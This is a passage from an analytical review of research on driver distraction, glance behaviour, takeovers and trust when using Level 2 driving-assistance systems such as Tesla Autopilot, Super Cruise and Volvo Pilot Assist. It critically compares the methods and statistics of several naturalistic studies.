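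Russell and colleagues lent cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The ten cars were two each of the Audi Q7, Infiniti Q50, Mercedes-Benz E350, Tesla Model S and Volvo XC90. All of them required hands on the wheel. Some had lane centering, while others began to steer only as the car approached a lane marking. The drivers covered 216,585 miles. At 40 mph or more, they had both steering and speed automation on for 43% of the distance, one of the two for 31%, and neither for 26%.

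For each driver, the team randomly sampled up to twelve 15-second clips from each of these three conditions. They found no increase in secondary tasks with both functions on, and drivers looked away from the road for similar amounts of time in all three conditions. A smaller study of drives longer than two hours gave similar results.

Drivers also reacted quickly when the car told them to take the wheel. In 118 of the 449 alerts the team examined, the driver's hands were off the wheel, and the average reaction took 0.94 seconds. Some drivers took much longer or did nothing, but they were deliberately testing the system, often while explaining it to a passenger. They were looking ahead in clear weather and light traffic. Most people would not behave this way after a year with the same car, so results from a four-week loan may not apply to experienced users.

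### Owners compared with newcomers

Dunn and colleagues compared these newcomers with 30 people who drove their own cars, mostly from model years 2014 to 2017. Virginia Tech recorded each owner for about a year between November 2016 and June 2018. In the table, "off" means the systems were available but inactive.

| | Owners, on | Owners, off | Newcomers, on | Newcomers, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
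| Clips with a secondary task | 58% | 47% | 60% | 69% |
| Time with eyes off the road ahead | 20.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Time looking at things unrelated to driving | 10.7% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Average longest off-road glance | 1.35 s | 0.94 s | 1.22 s | 1.40 s |
| Off-road glances longer than 2 seconds | 4.4% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% |

The owners' clips lasted 10 seconds and the newcomers' lasted 15. Because longer clips capture more tasks, comparing driving with the system on and off within each group is safer than comparing the two groups.

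Owners did more secondary tasks with Level 2 on and looked away from the road for an extra 0.73 seconds in every 10. They spent most of that extra time (0.63 seconds) looking at things unrelated to driving, such as a phone or the centre console, rather than at the mirrors or instrument panel.

Dunn and colleagues express the difference in tasks as an odds ratio:

odds = share of clips with a task ÷ share of clips without one

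For the owners, the odds of a task appearing in a clip were 58 ÷ 42 = 1.38 with Level 2 on and 47 ÷ 53 = 0.89 with it off, an odds ratio of about 1.56. The team's statistical model, which allowed for differences between drivers, gave 1.54 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.30). For tasks that involved looking away or using a hand, the ratio was 1.81 (1.20 to 2.74). Here, an odds ratio of 1.54 means that the share of clips with a task was higher by about a quarter, not by half.

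Owners did no more secondary tasks with only ACC or only lane keeping on than with that system off. This suggests that the combination matters, although there were only 133 pairs of clips for ACC and 71 for lane keeping, compared with 200 for both together.

Newcomers did fewer secondary tasks with Level 2 on than with it off, and Dunn and colleagues suggest that this was because newcomers did not yet trust the system. The difference was clearest for tasks such as talking to a passenger or on a hands-free phone, and there was no reliable difference for tasks that involved the eyes or hands. Conversation depends partly on who is in the car, and the researchers did not match the newcomers' clips as they had the owners'. Some of the newcomers' apparent caution may therefore be due to their having passengers less often when Level 2 was on.

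The owners had more experience than the newcomers, but they were also driving their own cars and had not had the newcomers' 90 minutes of training. Experience probably explains part of the contrast. When Dunn and colleagues excluded five people who had owned their cars for less than three months, the odds ratio for tasks involving the eyes or hands rose from 1.81 to about 2.

A more serious problem is that several of the owners' cars had lane keeping assistance instead of lane centering, so they were not true Level 2 cars. Dunn and colleagues counted them as Level 2 when lane keeping assistance and ACC were both on. The only cars they knew to have continuous lane centering were the 12 Teslas, whose owners did not do noticeably more secondary tasks with the system on. However, with Level 2 on, 9.3% of the Tesla owners' glances at things unrelated to driving lasted more than 2 seconds, compared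 with 6.7% for the owners as a whole. Twelve drivers are too few to rule out an increase in tasks, but the figures of 58% and 47% come from a mixture of systems.

### Crashes, near-crashes and drowsiness

Doing more secondary tasks does not necessarily lead to more crashes. A glance at a phone may be less dangerous with Level 2 on if drivers choose safe moments and the car keeps its lane and distance. Dunn and colleagues make this point and also compare how often crashes and near-crashes occurred.

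Owners had an average of 0.23 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 minutes with any of the systems on and 0.20 with them off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For newcomers, the rates were 0.20 and 0.10, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The newcomers' rates are based on only 24 events with a system on and 30 with none on, nearly all of them near-crashes. Russell and colleagues had found no reliable link between system use and crashes or near-crashes in the same recordings.

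Selection is a bigger problem for these rates than for the figures on secondary tasks, because the rates cover all driving rather than matched clips. Among owners, 29% of events with the system off happened in business or industrial areas, compared with 9% of events with a system on. If city driving produces more near-crashes whether the system is on or off, this difference may hide an increase in risk from using the system on a motorway.

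The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), a summary of the same research, reports signs of drowsiness in 5.4% of newcomers' clips with Level 2 on and 3.4% with no system on. Coders checked for drowsiness in only 919 clips across three conditions. If the clips were evenly divided, those percentages represent about 17 drowsy clips and 10, a difference small enough to be chance. The owners showed signs of drowsiness in only 0.6% of trips.

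### More tasks, or the same tasks at different times?

Two later studies used recordings from the same owner fleet. In *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021) studied 148 clips from 19 owners. With the systems on, drivers looked away from the road for longer and were more likely to be browsing on their phones. These results support those of Dunn and colleagues but are not independent evidence, because both teams drew on the same group of drivers.

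Klauer, Han and colleagues also returned to the newcomers, comparing the 82 who had spent more than three hours with Level 2 on to 33 owners. They classed tasks as high-risk (such as texting) or low-risk (such as adjusting the radio) based on whether an earlier study of ordinary cars had linked them to crashes. As the newcomers gained experience, they did more high-risk tasks with Level 2 on and fewer with it available but off.

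Russell and colleagues had found no overall increase in the same recordings. Both results can be correct, because an average over all tasks and all four weeks can hide an increase in texting, especially if conversation becomes less common. The 82 drivers were also the heavier users of the system, who may have trusted it more from the start.

The fall in high-risk tasks with the system off suggests that drivers may have been moving their phone use to times when the car was steering. A small shift could produce the owners' results. Dunn and colleagues had 200 clips in each condition, and drivers did a secondary task in about 116 of those with Level 2 on and 94 of those with it off. If drivers would otherwise have done tasks in 105 clips of each set, moving 11 tasks from system-off to system-on driving would produce these counts without increasing the total.

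Whether this is harmful depends on how well the system drives while the driver is busy. A driver who postpones a text message until the car is steering on an empty motorway may be safer than one who sends it while steering by hand, but a driver who sends twice as many because the car is steering has more chances to miss a silent failure. Both drivers text more with the system on than off, so researchers also need to know how many tasks each driver does in total to tell the two patterns apart.

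### Newer cars and the combined analysis

These cars were among the first with Level 2, and most were expensive. Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (2024) covers 47 vehicles from a newer Virginia Tech study that includes cheaper cars. Safe-D is a university research centre funded by the US transport department. On trips with Level 2, drivers had it on for an average of 7.2 of 22.8 minutes, about 32% of the time, mostly on motorways.

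Drivers used Level 2 at much the same times of day and on much the same dates as they drove in general, so matching road type seems more important than matching the hour. Drivers mostly overrode the system by braking or accelerating. They seldom overrode it by steering, and when they did, they were probably changing lanes without a turn signal. The researchers saw some possible misuse, but Safe-D concludes that excessive misuse may be less common than people had expected. The researchers did not compare secondary tasks with the system on and off.

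The broadest comparison so far, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026), combined four naturalistic datasets: one of drivers new to Level 2, two of experienced users, and one of people driving cars with no automation. Drivers did secondary tasks significantly more often, and for a significantly larger share of their time, when Level 2 was on than when it was available but inactive.

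Most of the earlier analyses counted whether a task appeared in a short clip. By that measure, a driver who glances at a phone for two seconds counts the same as one who types throughout. The share of time depends on both how often drivers do tasks and how long each one takes:

share of time = tasks per hour × average length in seconds ÷ 3,600

A driver who does six 20-second tasks an hour spends 3.3% of the time on them. With nine 30-second tasks an hour, the share rises to 7.5%. The number of tasks has increased by half, but the time during which something could go wrong unseen has more than doubled.

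Experience had a different effect on tasks involving the centre console or instrument panel, where drivers new to Level 2 took longer than experienced users did. The new users may have been learning where things were, so a long look at the controls in an unfamiliar car is weak evidence that a driver has stopped supervising.

The 2026 analysis deserves more weight than the 2018 finding of no increase because it covers more kinds of driver and measures time as well as frequency. It also agrees with results from outside Virginia Tech. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier IIHS and MIT finding about people lent a Volvo S90 for a four-week trial. In the later part of the trial, they were more likely to be using their eyes and hands for something other than driving when ACC and lane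 centering were on than when they were driving manually.

There is now fairly strong evidence that drivers do more secondary tasks while Level 2 automation is on. The evidence that the system causes them to do more tasks overall is much weaker, because drivers in all these studies chose when to use it.

### Long glances

Average glance times can hide the few long glances that matter most for safety. In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week. The drivers looked at the road ahead for 74% of glance time and at the instrument panel for 13%. Their single glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on.

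They also looked away from the road for longer in total within a cluster of glances. Clusters matter because a brief look up may not be enough to take in the traffic. A driver who makes three 2-second glances at a screen, with half a second on the road between them, has looked away for 6 of 7 seconds without any glance longer than 2 seconds. At 65 mph, the car travels about 200 metres in those 7 seconds.

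Gaspar and Carney asked participants to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable on one stretch of busy interstate. All the driving was therefore on the same road, and drivers had less reason to save Autopilot for times when they wanted to do something else. These are advantages over comparing ordinary trips, but ten drivers and one week are a small sample.

Cars can now collect glance data automatically and at a larger scale. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) uses eye-tracking and touchscreen data recorded in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles between February 2022 and February 2023. It compares manual driving with driving with both lane centering and ACC on. Its model accounted for 97% of the variation in the length of in-car glances across three speed ranges, with lane centering on and off.

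The Mercedes data contain no information about the drivers or their surroundings, so although the researchers could group glances by speed, they could not check whether drivers had used lane centering in lighter traffic. The vehicles were test cars, some of which employees used for commuting and leisure, so these drivers may have known the system unusually well.

### Testing why drivers switch the system on

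A larger Virginia Tech study should help to show whether drivers decide to do another task before or after they switch on the automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes the plan. The researchers will use recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months, to examine whether people switch on Level 2 when they plan to do something else or are becoming drowsy. As of July 2026, the foundation's project page gave no results.

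Continuous recordings show the order of events, which can help explain why drivers use their phones with the system on. If drivers often pick up a phone within a few seconds of switching the system on, they probably already had the phone in mind. If they pick it up at no particular time, perhaps ten minutes later when the car has been driving well, the automation is more likely to have encouraged them. Neither pattern would be proof, since clearing traffic may also prompt a driver to switch the system on and start a task.

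Cooper and colleagues argue that naturalistic studies may need true experimental control, because what drivers do depends so much on the situation. Researchers could, for example, ask volunteers to leave Level 2 off on randomly chosen days. Differences in traffic, mood and plans should then average out between those days and the rest. This would give a firmer answer but would be somewhat less realistic, because drivers would be following an instruction they would never get in ordinary life.

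### Hands-free and city-street systems

The owners and newcomers drove cars that required hands on the wheel. Hands-free systems that monitor the driver's gaze with a camera could produce different results in either direction. The camera may prevent long glances at a phone, but having both hands free makes it easier to hold the phone.

There is still little independent data on whether drivers do more secondary tasks with the system on. In *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes* (2024), researchers lent cars with General Motors' Super Cruise to 12 drivers near Washington, D.C., for ten days. They studied the narrower question of how drivers handled lane changes that the car carried out.

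None of the comparisons described here gives separate results for systems that also work on city streets, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is based on interviews with 17 users, so it relies on their own accounts of their driving rather than video. The dataset published by Wang and Zhou in November 2026 is much larger, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, and about two-thirds of the clips involve carmakers' own systems. But its only video is of the road ahead, so researchers cannot tell whether a driver was holding a phone. Each clip also covers just the 10 seconds before and after the system switched off, which leaves out most ordinary driving.

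City-street systems also make the standard comparison harder. Several of the 17 interviewees used Full Self-Driving for at least 90% of their driving. The rest is their only "available but inactive" driving, and it may consist largely of awkward junctions, car parks or journeys they wanted to drive themselves. Drivers are unlikely to text in those situations, so using them as the baseline would make the system look more distracting than it is. Researchers would do better to compare these drivers with similar people in cars without the system, or with their own driving before they had it.

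## Takeovers and glances recorded in everyday driving

To learn whether drivers look up and act when needed, researchers study the seconds around a system disengagement, when the driver takes over or the automation switches itself off. Counts of secondary tasks show only how often drivers are busy with something else. MIT researchers have done much of the work on disengagements, with Teslas and Cadillacs. A far larger collection, covering many makes of car, appeared in November 2026.

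### The argument over functional vigilance

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019) reached the unusually reassuring conclusion that drivers responded in time to every "tricky situation" it examined, meaning one that could in theory have ended in a crash. The study used MIT's recordings of Tesla drivers, who covered 34.8% of their miles on Autopilot. Annotators reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and marked 8,729 tricky situations. For each one, several people discussed the driver's response until they agreed on whether it had come in time.

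The researchers called this functional vigilance, which covers both noticing that something is wrong and choosing sensibly when to let the car drive and when to take over. A driver who looks away on an empty road but takes over well before a difficult junction would count as functionally vigilant.

Few of the tricky situations became urgent. According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology news site Slashdot, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of them and responded promptly once it had developed in 4.5%. The other 4.9% were unclassified. Rei gives a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations, so the 4.5% comes to about 390. These 390 are the best evidence of how drivers responded to problems that had already developed. Even with no late responses among them, the true rate of late responses in such situations could be as high as 0.8%, or about one in 130, at the 95%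 confidence level.

A more basic difficulty is that the annotators started from disengagements. A driver who never notices a hazard does not switch the system off, so there is no disengagement to annotate when the car or another road user avoids the collision. A crash results if nobody avoids it, and *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, a critique by the journalist Edward Niedermeyer in The Drive, notes that the data contained no crashes.

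The absence of crashes is weak evidence because dangerous failures are rare. Rei puts the total distance at 323,384 miles, of which about 112,500 would have been on Autopilot. If the car made a dangerous silent error once every 10,000 Autopilot miles and drivers missed one in 20, the recordings would contain about 11 errors, and drivers would have had a 57% chance of catching them all.

The drivers were also unusual. Niedermeyer points out that the researchers recruited Tesla owners through flyers, online forums and word of mouth, so many may have been enthusiasts or shareholders who wanted the car to look safe. Other participants borrowed MIT's own cars after background checks and more training than most buyers get. Fridman and colleagues acknowledged that the owners were technically minded and that the sample had no teenage drivers. One participating owner, replying to Rei's post, reported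 mostly ignoring the cameras and paying extra attention because of them perhaps 1% of the time, but people are not always good judges of how being watched affects them.

Fridman and colleagues offered two explanations for their result: drivers learned the system's limits by using it, and tricky situations were common enough to keep them from trusting it too much. The same owner had learned, for example, that Autopilot worked poorly at the crest of a hill. The annotated situations alone averaged at least one for every 13 miles on Autopilot. Fewer than a quarter of the cars had even Tesla's second-generation hardware, so drivers were often reminded that the system could fail.

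Rei observes that if frequent problems kept these drivers alert, drivers of a more reliable system may be less alert. The crashes in the Volvo test-track experiment, which followed half an hour of faultless automation, support this. The MIT result is reasonable evidence that early Autopilot owners handled the problems they had learned to expect, but it doesn't apply to newer software that fails less often.

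### Eyes and hands on Autopilot

Later MIT analyses measured attention directly, using frame-by-frame video. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) compared where drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off on the motorway, in 290 non-emergency cases.

Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on, and fewer of them helped with driving, as checking a mirror does. Drivers looked down or at the centre console most often and for longest, and 22% of those glances lasted more than two seconds. The length of their glances at the road hardly changed, so they did not make up for the longer off-road glances by watching the road for longer in between.

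The researchers turned these patterns into a statistical model of how long each glance lasts and where the eyes go next. Engineers can use it to generate realistic sequences of glances and test how often a driver would be looking away when a hazard appears. They can also use it to set limits for attention reminders.

In *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (Morando and colleagues, 2021), members of the same team followed 16 Tesla owners from the moment they switched Autopilot on to find out whether attention fades the longer it is in use. Attention dropped immediately rather than gradually. As soon as the system was on, glances down and at the centre console rose above 18%, and the share of hands-free driving went up by 32%, although Autopilot requires hands on the wheel. Both stayed at about those levels until the driver prepared to switch the system off.

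A vigilance decrement or passive fatigue would have built up over minutes, so neither can explain such a sudden change. The drivers may have decided that supervising takes less attention, or they may have switched Autopilot on because they already wanted to look at something else. The timing fits both explanations. The sample is also narrow, with 16 owners in free-flowing traffic.

These results are compatible with functional vigilance. Drivers looked away more with Autopilot on, but they returned their attention to driving before they took over, which Fridman and colleagues' annotators would have seen as an anticipatory response. This works when drivers choose when to take over, but a silent failure doesn't give them that choice and could easily occur during one of the long glances at the console.

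### When a hands-free system switches itself off

For *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) lent 14 people a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise for a month each. Over 5,514 miles of driving with Super Cruise on, the system disengaged itself 265 times, or about once every 21 miles. Most of these disengagements happened in daylight on dry roads. The researchers had usable video of 187 and compared the ten seconds before each with the ten seconds after.

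| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at the road | 80% | 69% |
| Glances at the instrument cluster | 6% | 24% |
| Glances down or at the centre console | 8% | 3% |
| Length of a long glance at the road (85th percentile) | 6.6 s | 1.8 s |

Drivers stopped looking at the console, which suggests that they dropped their secondary tasks, but much of that attention went to the instrument cluster. They shifted their gaze 43% more often, mostly between the cluster and the road, and checked the mirrors less. Their off-road glances did not get reliably longer, but they no longer watched the road for more than a second or two at a time.

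The system's design probably explains much of this. In 89% of the disengagements, Super Cruise stopped steering but left adaptive cruise control (ACC) on, so drivers had a reason to check which functions were still working. Drivers in Pipkorn's Swedish road study also looked at the instrument panel first after most requests. A spoken message, or a display that showed at a glance which functions were still on, might help drivers keep their eyes on the road.

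Most drivers had at least one hand on the wheel within 1.5 seconds, but the share of glances at the road did not begin to recover until 6.1 seconds, by which time a car at 65 mph has travelled about 180 metres. Drivers who had been hands-free took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those who already had a hand on the wheel. Both times are close to laboratory averages. Super Cruise reduces the danger of the extra 0.6 seconds because it keeps centring the car until the driver actively steers.

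### Sixteen thousand takeovers

Apart from Fridman's, the MIT studies each cover one make of car and at most a few hundred takeovers. Wang and Zhou's ADAS-TO dataset covers 99 models from 23 makes. Its 364 drivers used recording equipment based on openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai. On some drives openpilot controlled the car, and on the others it only recorded data while the manufacturer's own system controlled the car.

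Many of the 16,446 takeovers had nothing to do with a failure. The researchers sorted them by what the driver did next:

| Situation | Clips |
|---|---|
| Carrying on in the lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 |
| Turning | 4,192 |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 |
| Changing lanes or merging | 2,581 |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 |

About 60% of the takeovers were therefore planned manoeuvres. A researcher without video of the road might count them as evidence of trouble. A blind recheck of 325 clips agreed with the original label only 79% of the time. Wang and Zhou based their main analysis on 6,206 takeovers from the first group that reviewers had confirmed by watching the whole clip.

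In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. This lead is not good evidence of foresight, because pressing the brake usually switches the automation off, so the driver's action comes first almost by definition. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), an earlier MIT study of two Autopilot users over 98 trips, found that even small wheel movements and speed changes led to disengagement. A researcher who times the takeover from the moment of disengagement may therefore start timing after the driver has already acted.

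### Closing on the vehicle ahead

A car can remain at risk of a collision just after the driver takes over. In 2,031 of the reviewed cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision (TTC) fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average TTC reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Because this figure comes from an averaged curve, it does not measure reaction time.

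The 78.5% is less alarming than it looks, partly because Wang and Zhou start the second period at the instant of disengagement. If TTC was falling steadily until then, it was already lower than at any earlier time, so the case counts as a drop whatever the driver does next.

TTC can also keep falling while a driver brakes quite adequately. It starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than:

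(closing speed)² ÷ gap

A car 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 8 m/s has a TTC of 5 seconds. The threshold is 64 ÷ 40 = 1.6 m/s². A driver who brakes gently, at a steady 1 m/s², stops closing after 8 seconds, 8 metres from the lorry. TTC falls to 4 seconds during the braking before it rises again.

The size of the drop in time to collision (TTC) is more informative. Across all the reviewed takeovers with a closing gap, the median lowest TTC fell from 12.8 seconds before disengagement to 8.7 seconds after, which is still comfortable. Wang and Zhou estimate that in about three-quarters of the 2,031 cases, the conflict was over within five seconds, meaning that the car had stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or TTC had returned to its earlier level. The estimate is uncertain because in 772 cases the recording equipment lost track of the vehicle ahead before either happened. The data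 also cannot show what would have happened if the driver had left the automation on.

In a separate analysis, Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers with unusually small safety margins, hard braking or abrupt movement. In 43% the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 11% another vehicle had cut in. Among the rapid-closing cases, time to collision fell below 2 seconds in 40%, and 17% of drivers braked harder than 5 m/s².

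In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or did not match. A silent failure might produce data like this. However, the recordings do not show which sensor or program was at fault, or whether the manufacturer's system used the same information.

### Looming as a trigger for braking and takeover

Wang and Zhou also asked what prompts drivers to brake and to take over. They calculated looming, the growth of the vehicle ahead in the driver's view, from the car's data:

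looming = closing speed ÷ gap = 1 ÷ TTC

At 8 m/s and 40 metres, looming is 0.2 per second. To relate it to braking, they fitted a car-following model, a formula for how a driver adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead. Gazis, Herman and Rothery devised this one in 1961. The team fitted it to 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle for at least five seconds:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

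Speed is in m/s, the gap in metres and braking in m/s². The formula uses the gap and looming from about a third of a second earlier. It gives these values:

| Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Looming (per second) | Predicted braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 8 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 40 | 16 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| 15 | 40 | 8 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.1 |

Drivers brake twice as hard when the looming doubles. For the same looming, they brake harder at higher speed and slightly harder when the gap is short. For drivers whose data were not used to fit the model, its typical error in predicting the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres, or 1.84 metres when it also had to predict what the vehicle ahead would do. A model with a different formula did about as well, so the good fit does not prove that looming is the cue drivers use.

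The researchers then applied the model to the seconds before a takeover, while the automation was still active. They started it from the car's actual speed and gap one second earlier and calculated how much looming there would have been if a typical human had been braking. Any actual looming above that amount is excess. For example, if the car is closing at 8 m/s on a 40-metre gap and the human model would have reduced the closing speed to 7.6 m/s, looming is 0.20 instead of 0.19 and the excess is 0.01.

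Drivers were more likely to take over when the excess was larger. Across 1,887 episodes of closing, 308 of which ended in disengagement, each additional 0.01 of excess raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20% (95% confidence interval 10% to 31%). The estimate controls for speed and looming, so drivers seem to respond to how the car is handling the approach as well as to how urgent it is.

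Excess looming adds little as a predictor, though. Given one quarter-second that ended in disengagement and one that did not, the statistical model identified the one that ended in disengagement 76.5% of the time with excess looming and 75.6% without it. The result fits the idea from simulator research that drivers supervising ACC react to looming beyond what they expect the car to allow. It does not test that idea directly, because the comparison is with average human braking and nobody recorded what these drivers expected.

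### Who the openpilot drivers are

Some of the recordings come from the researchers' own driving programme around Tampa, Florida, and openpilot users volunteered the rest. People who add driver-assistance equipment to their cars and share the data probably know more about automation than most owners. They may take over sooner because they know where it fails, but they may equally be more willing to test its limits. About a third of the clips show openpilot in control, and these provide little evidence of how people use the system their car came with.

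A few drivers contributed far more data than others. The link between excess looming and takeover remained when Wang and Zhou excluded the five drivers who contributed most, so it is one of the more robust findings. The percentages for close calls generalize less well because they describe clips chosen for being extreme.

Like Fridman's data, ADAS-TO contains no hazards that a driver failed to notice while the automation stayed on. To find such cases, researchers would have to search continuous recordings for hazards first, then check what the driver did, using video of both the road and the driver's face.

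## Field trials that follow drivers over weeks and months

Field trials with people new to Level 2 can show habits forming over weeks, while a short clip can show only what a driver was doing when she took over. Trials by MIT, IIHS and the University of Utah support parts of the common expectation that drivers come to trust a car that drives well and then watch the road less, but cast doubt on other parts.

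### How trust grows with experience

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that people rely on trust when a machine is too complex to understand fully. Few drivers know how lane centering finds the lane, so they judge it by how well it has steered so far. Drivers who trust the system more than its capabilities justify may misuse it, and those who trust it too little may leave a useful system off. Drivers can also differ in how much they adjust their trust to the situation. For example, one driver might trust the car on a straight motorway but take over before roadworks, while another might trust it equally in both places.

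In *Designer Driving*, Kazi applies the distinction between trust, an attitude, and reliance, a behaviour, to adaptive cruise control (ACC). A driver may trust the car and still watch the road, or distrust it and answer a message anyway. Researchers can therefore record reliance with cameras but have to ask drivers about trust.

Drivers learn little about a car's reliability from experience when failures are rare. If a car makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles on average, a driver who covers 1,000 miles in a month has about a 90% chance of seeing none. With a car ten times as reliable, the chance is about 99%. A month without errors gives her a reason to trust either car, even though it hardly helps her tell them apart.

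Trust in ACC seems to grow quickly and then level off. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 people who were new to ACC drive the same route ten times over two months. Their trust stabilised after about the fifth drive. Limitations they had read about but never encountered while driving tended to disappear from their mental models.

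For Level 2, Strayer and colleagues surveyed the 30 Utah commuters about every two weeks. Twenty drivers completed all four surveys. These are their average answers on a five-point scale:

| | Start | Week 2 | Week 4 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the automation | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.50 | 3.75 |
| It reduces the stress of driving | 2.85 | 3.35 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| I do more unrelated things when it is on | 2.60 | 3.00 | 2.85 | 3.25 |
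| I am uncomfortable using it without close monitoring | 3.70 | 3.40 | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| I am totally focused on the road even when it is on | 3.90 | 3.85 | 4.25 | 4.10 |
| I am surprised how often it malfunctions or shuts off | 3.15 | 2.85 | 3.15 | 2.95 |

All the trends except the last were statistically significant. Trust rose even though drivers reported no change in how often the system failed. They may have started out too wary, or they may have begun to trust the car too much. The survey cannot distinguish these possibilities because the researchers did not compare the ratings with how well each car performed. Drivers also reported both more unrelated activity and more focus on the road, which is hard to reconcile. Some may have answered as they thought a responsible driver should.

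Participants also rated their trust in automated driving before they first drove the car. Those with more trust were less likely to say at the end that the automation took the fun out of driving, but early trust was not reliably related to their other 10 final judgements. Their early views on how useful the automation would be were better predictors, for example of how much they said it reduced their stress (a correlation of 0.56).

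Strayer and colleagues found this surprising, because other researchers treat trust as vital to whether people use automation. But the correlation between early trust and wanting to use the automation as much as possible was 0.35, just short of the roughly 0.36 needed for statistical significance in a sample of 30. Also, none of the participants had used this kind of car when they gave their early ratings, so if trust depends on experience, those ratings should soon become outdated.

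The evidence is mixed on whether trust affects how drivers handle a failure. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted when ACC failed, but their trust did not. In the Volvo test-track experiment, however, all 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust, though they reported it after the crash.

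### The Volvo trials

In the first four-week IIHS and MIT trial of the Volvo S90, ten people used Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. In 2020, IIHS reported a more than twofold increase in driver inattention over the month. It later found errors in the video coding, recoded the footage, and raised the estimate to more than threefold.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) then compared this group (A) with two later ones (B and C). All 29 people lived around Boston and drove the same two model year 2017 cars. Analysts looked for visual-manual tasks, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating and grooming. They included only driving above 25 mph on limited-access roads.

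| Group and weeks | Hours with Pilot Assist on | Time on visual-manual tasks, manual driving | Time on visual-manual tasks, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers), weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers), weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers), weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% |

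In the first two weeks, groups A and B spent less time on other tasks with Pilot Assist than without it, much like the newcomers in the Virginia Tech loan study. By the last two weeks, they were spending more time on other tasks with Pilot Assist than without it. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on other tasks from the start.

The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, and the group's 24.7% amounts to about nine of those minutes. Nearly all of that time was spent eating, grooming or handling objects, so one driver eating a long meal could have changed the figure considerably. The odds ratio for group A's increase was 3.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 11.2, which just includes 1, or no change. Group B's was 4.37 (1.20 to 15.8).

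Drivers also used Pilot Assist less over the month. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some people tried it cautiously and then stopped using it. If the cautious drivers stopped and the relaxed ones continued, time spent on other tasks would rise even if nobody's habits changed. The analysis followed the same people throughout, but each contributed too little driving to fully separate this effect from changes in individual habits.

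Most of Group C's secondary tasks involved a phone or the car's controls, but drivers manipulated a phone for less than 1% of their Pilot Assist time. They probably spent much of the remaining secondary-task time holding a phone or pressing buttons, which takes a hand but not always the eyes.

### Why the third group differed

Two software updates that the researchers had not asked for changed the system between groups. In June 2017, before group B started, a dealer installed the first, which kept the automated steering on in places where it used to switch off, such as curves and exits without lane lines. The second, in July 2018 before group C, made the attention reminder more insistent, with a red icon and repeated tones.

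The researchers varied the training by group. For groups A and B, they worked largely from Volvo's material and emphasised the limits of the automation. For group C, they emphasised its benefits and demonstrated it before each participant drove.

For group C, the researchers also changed the recruitment criteria to require at least 100 miles of highway driving a week. This group used Pilot Assist for 25.9 hours in all, compared with 2.6 hours for group A and 3.0 for group B.

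Groups A and B had similar training and recruitment but different steering software, and both became more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half. The first update is therefore unlikely to explain group C's behaviour. The second update, the new training and the extra mileage coincided, so their effects cannot be separated. In the 2025 journal version, Reagan and colleagues favour mileage as the explanation, suggesting that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may adapt sooner.

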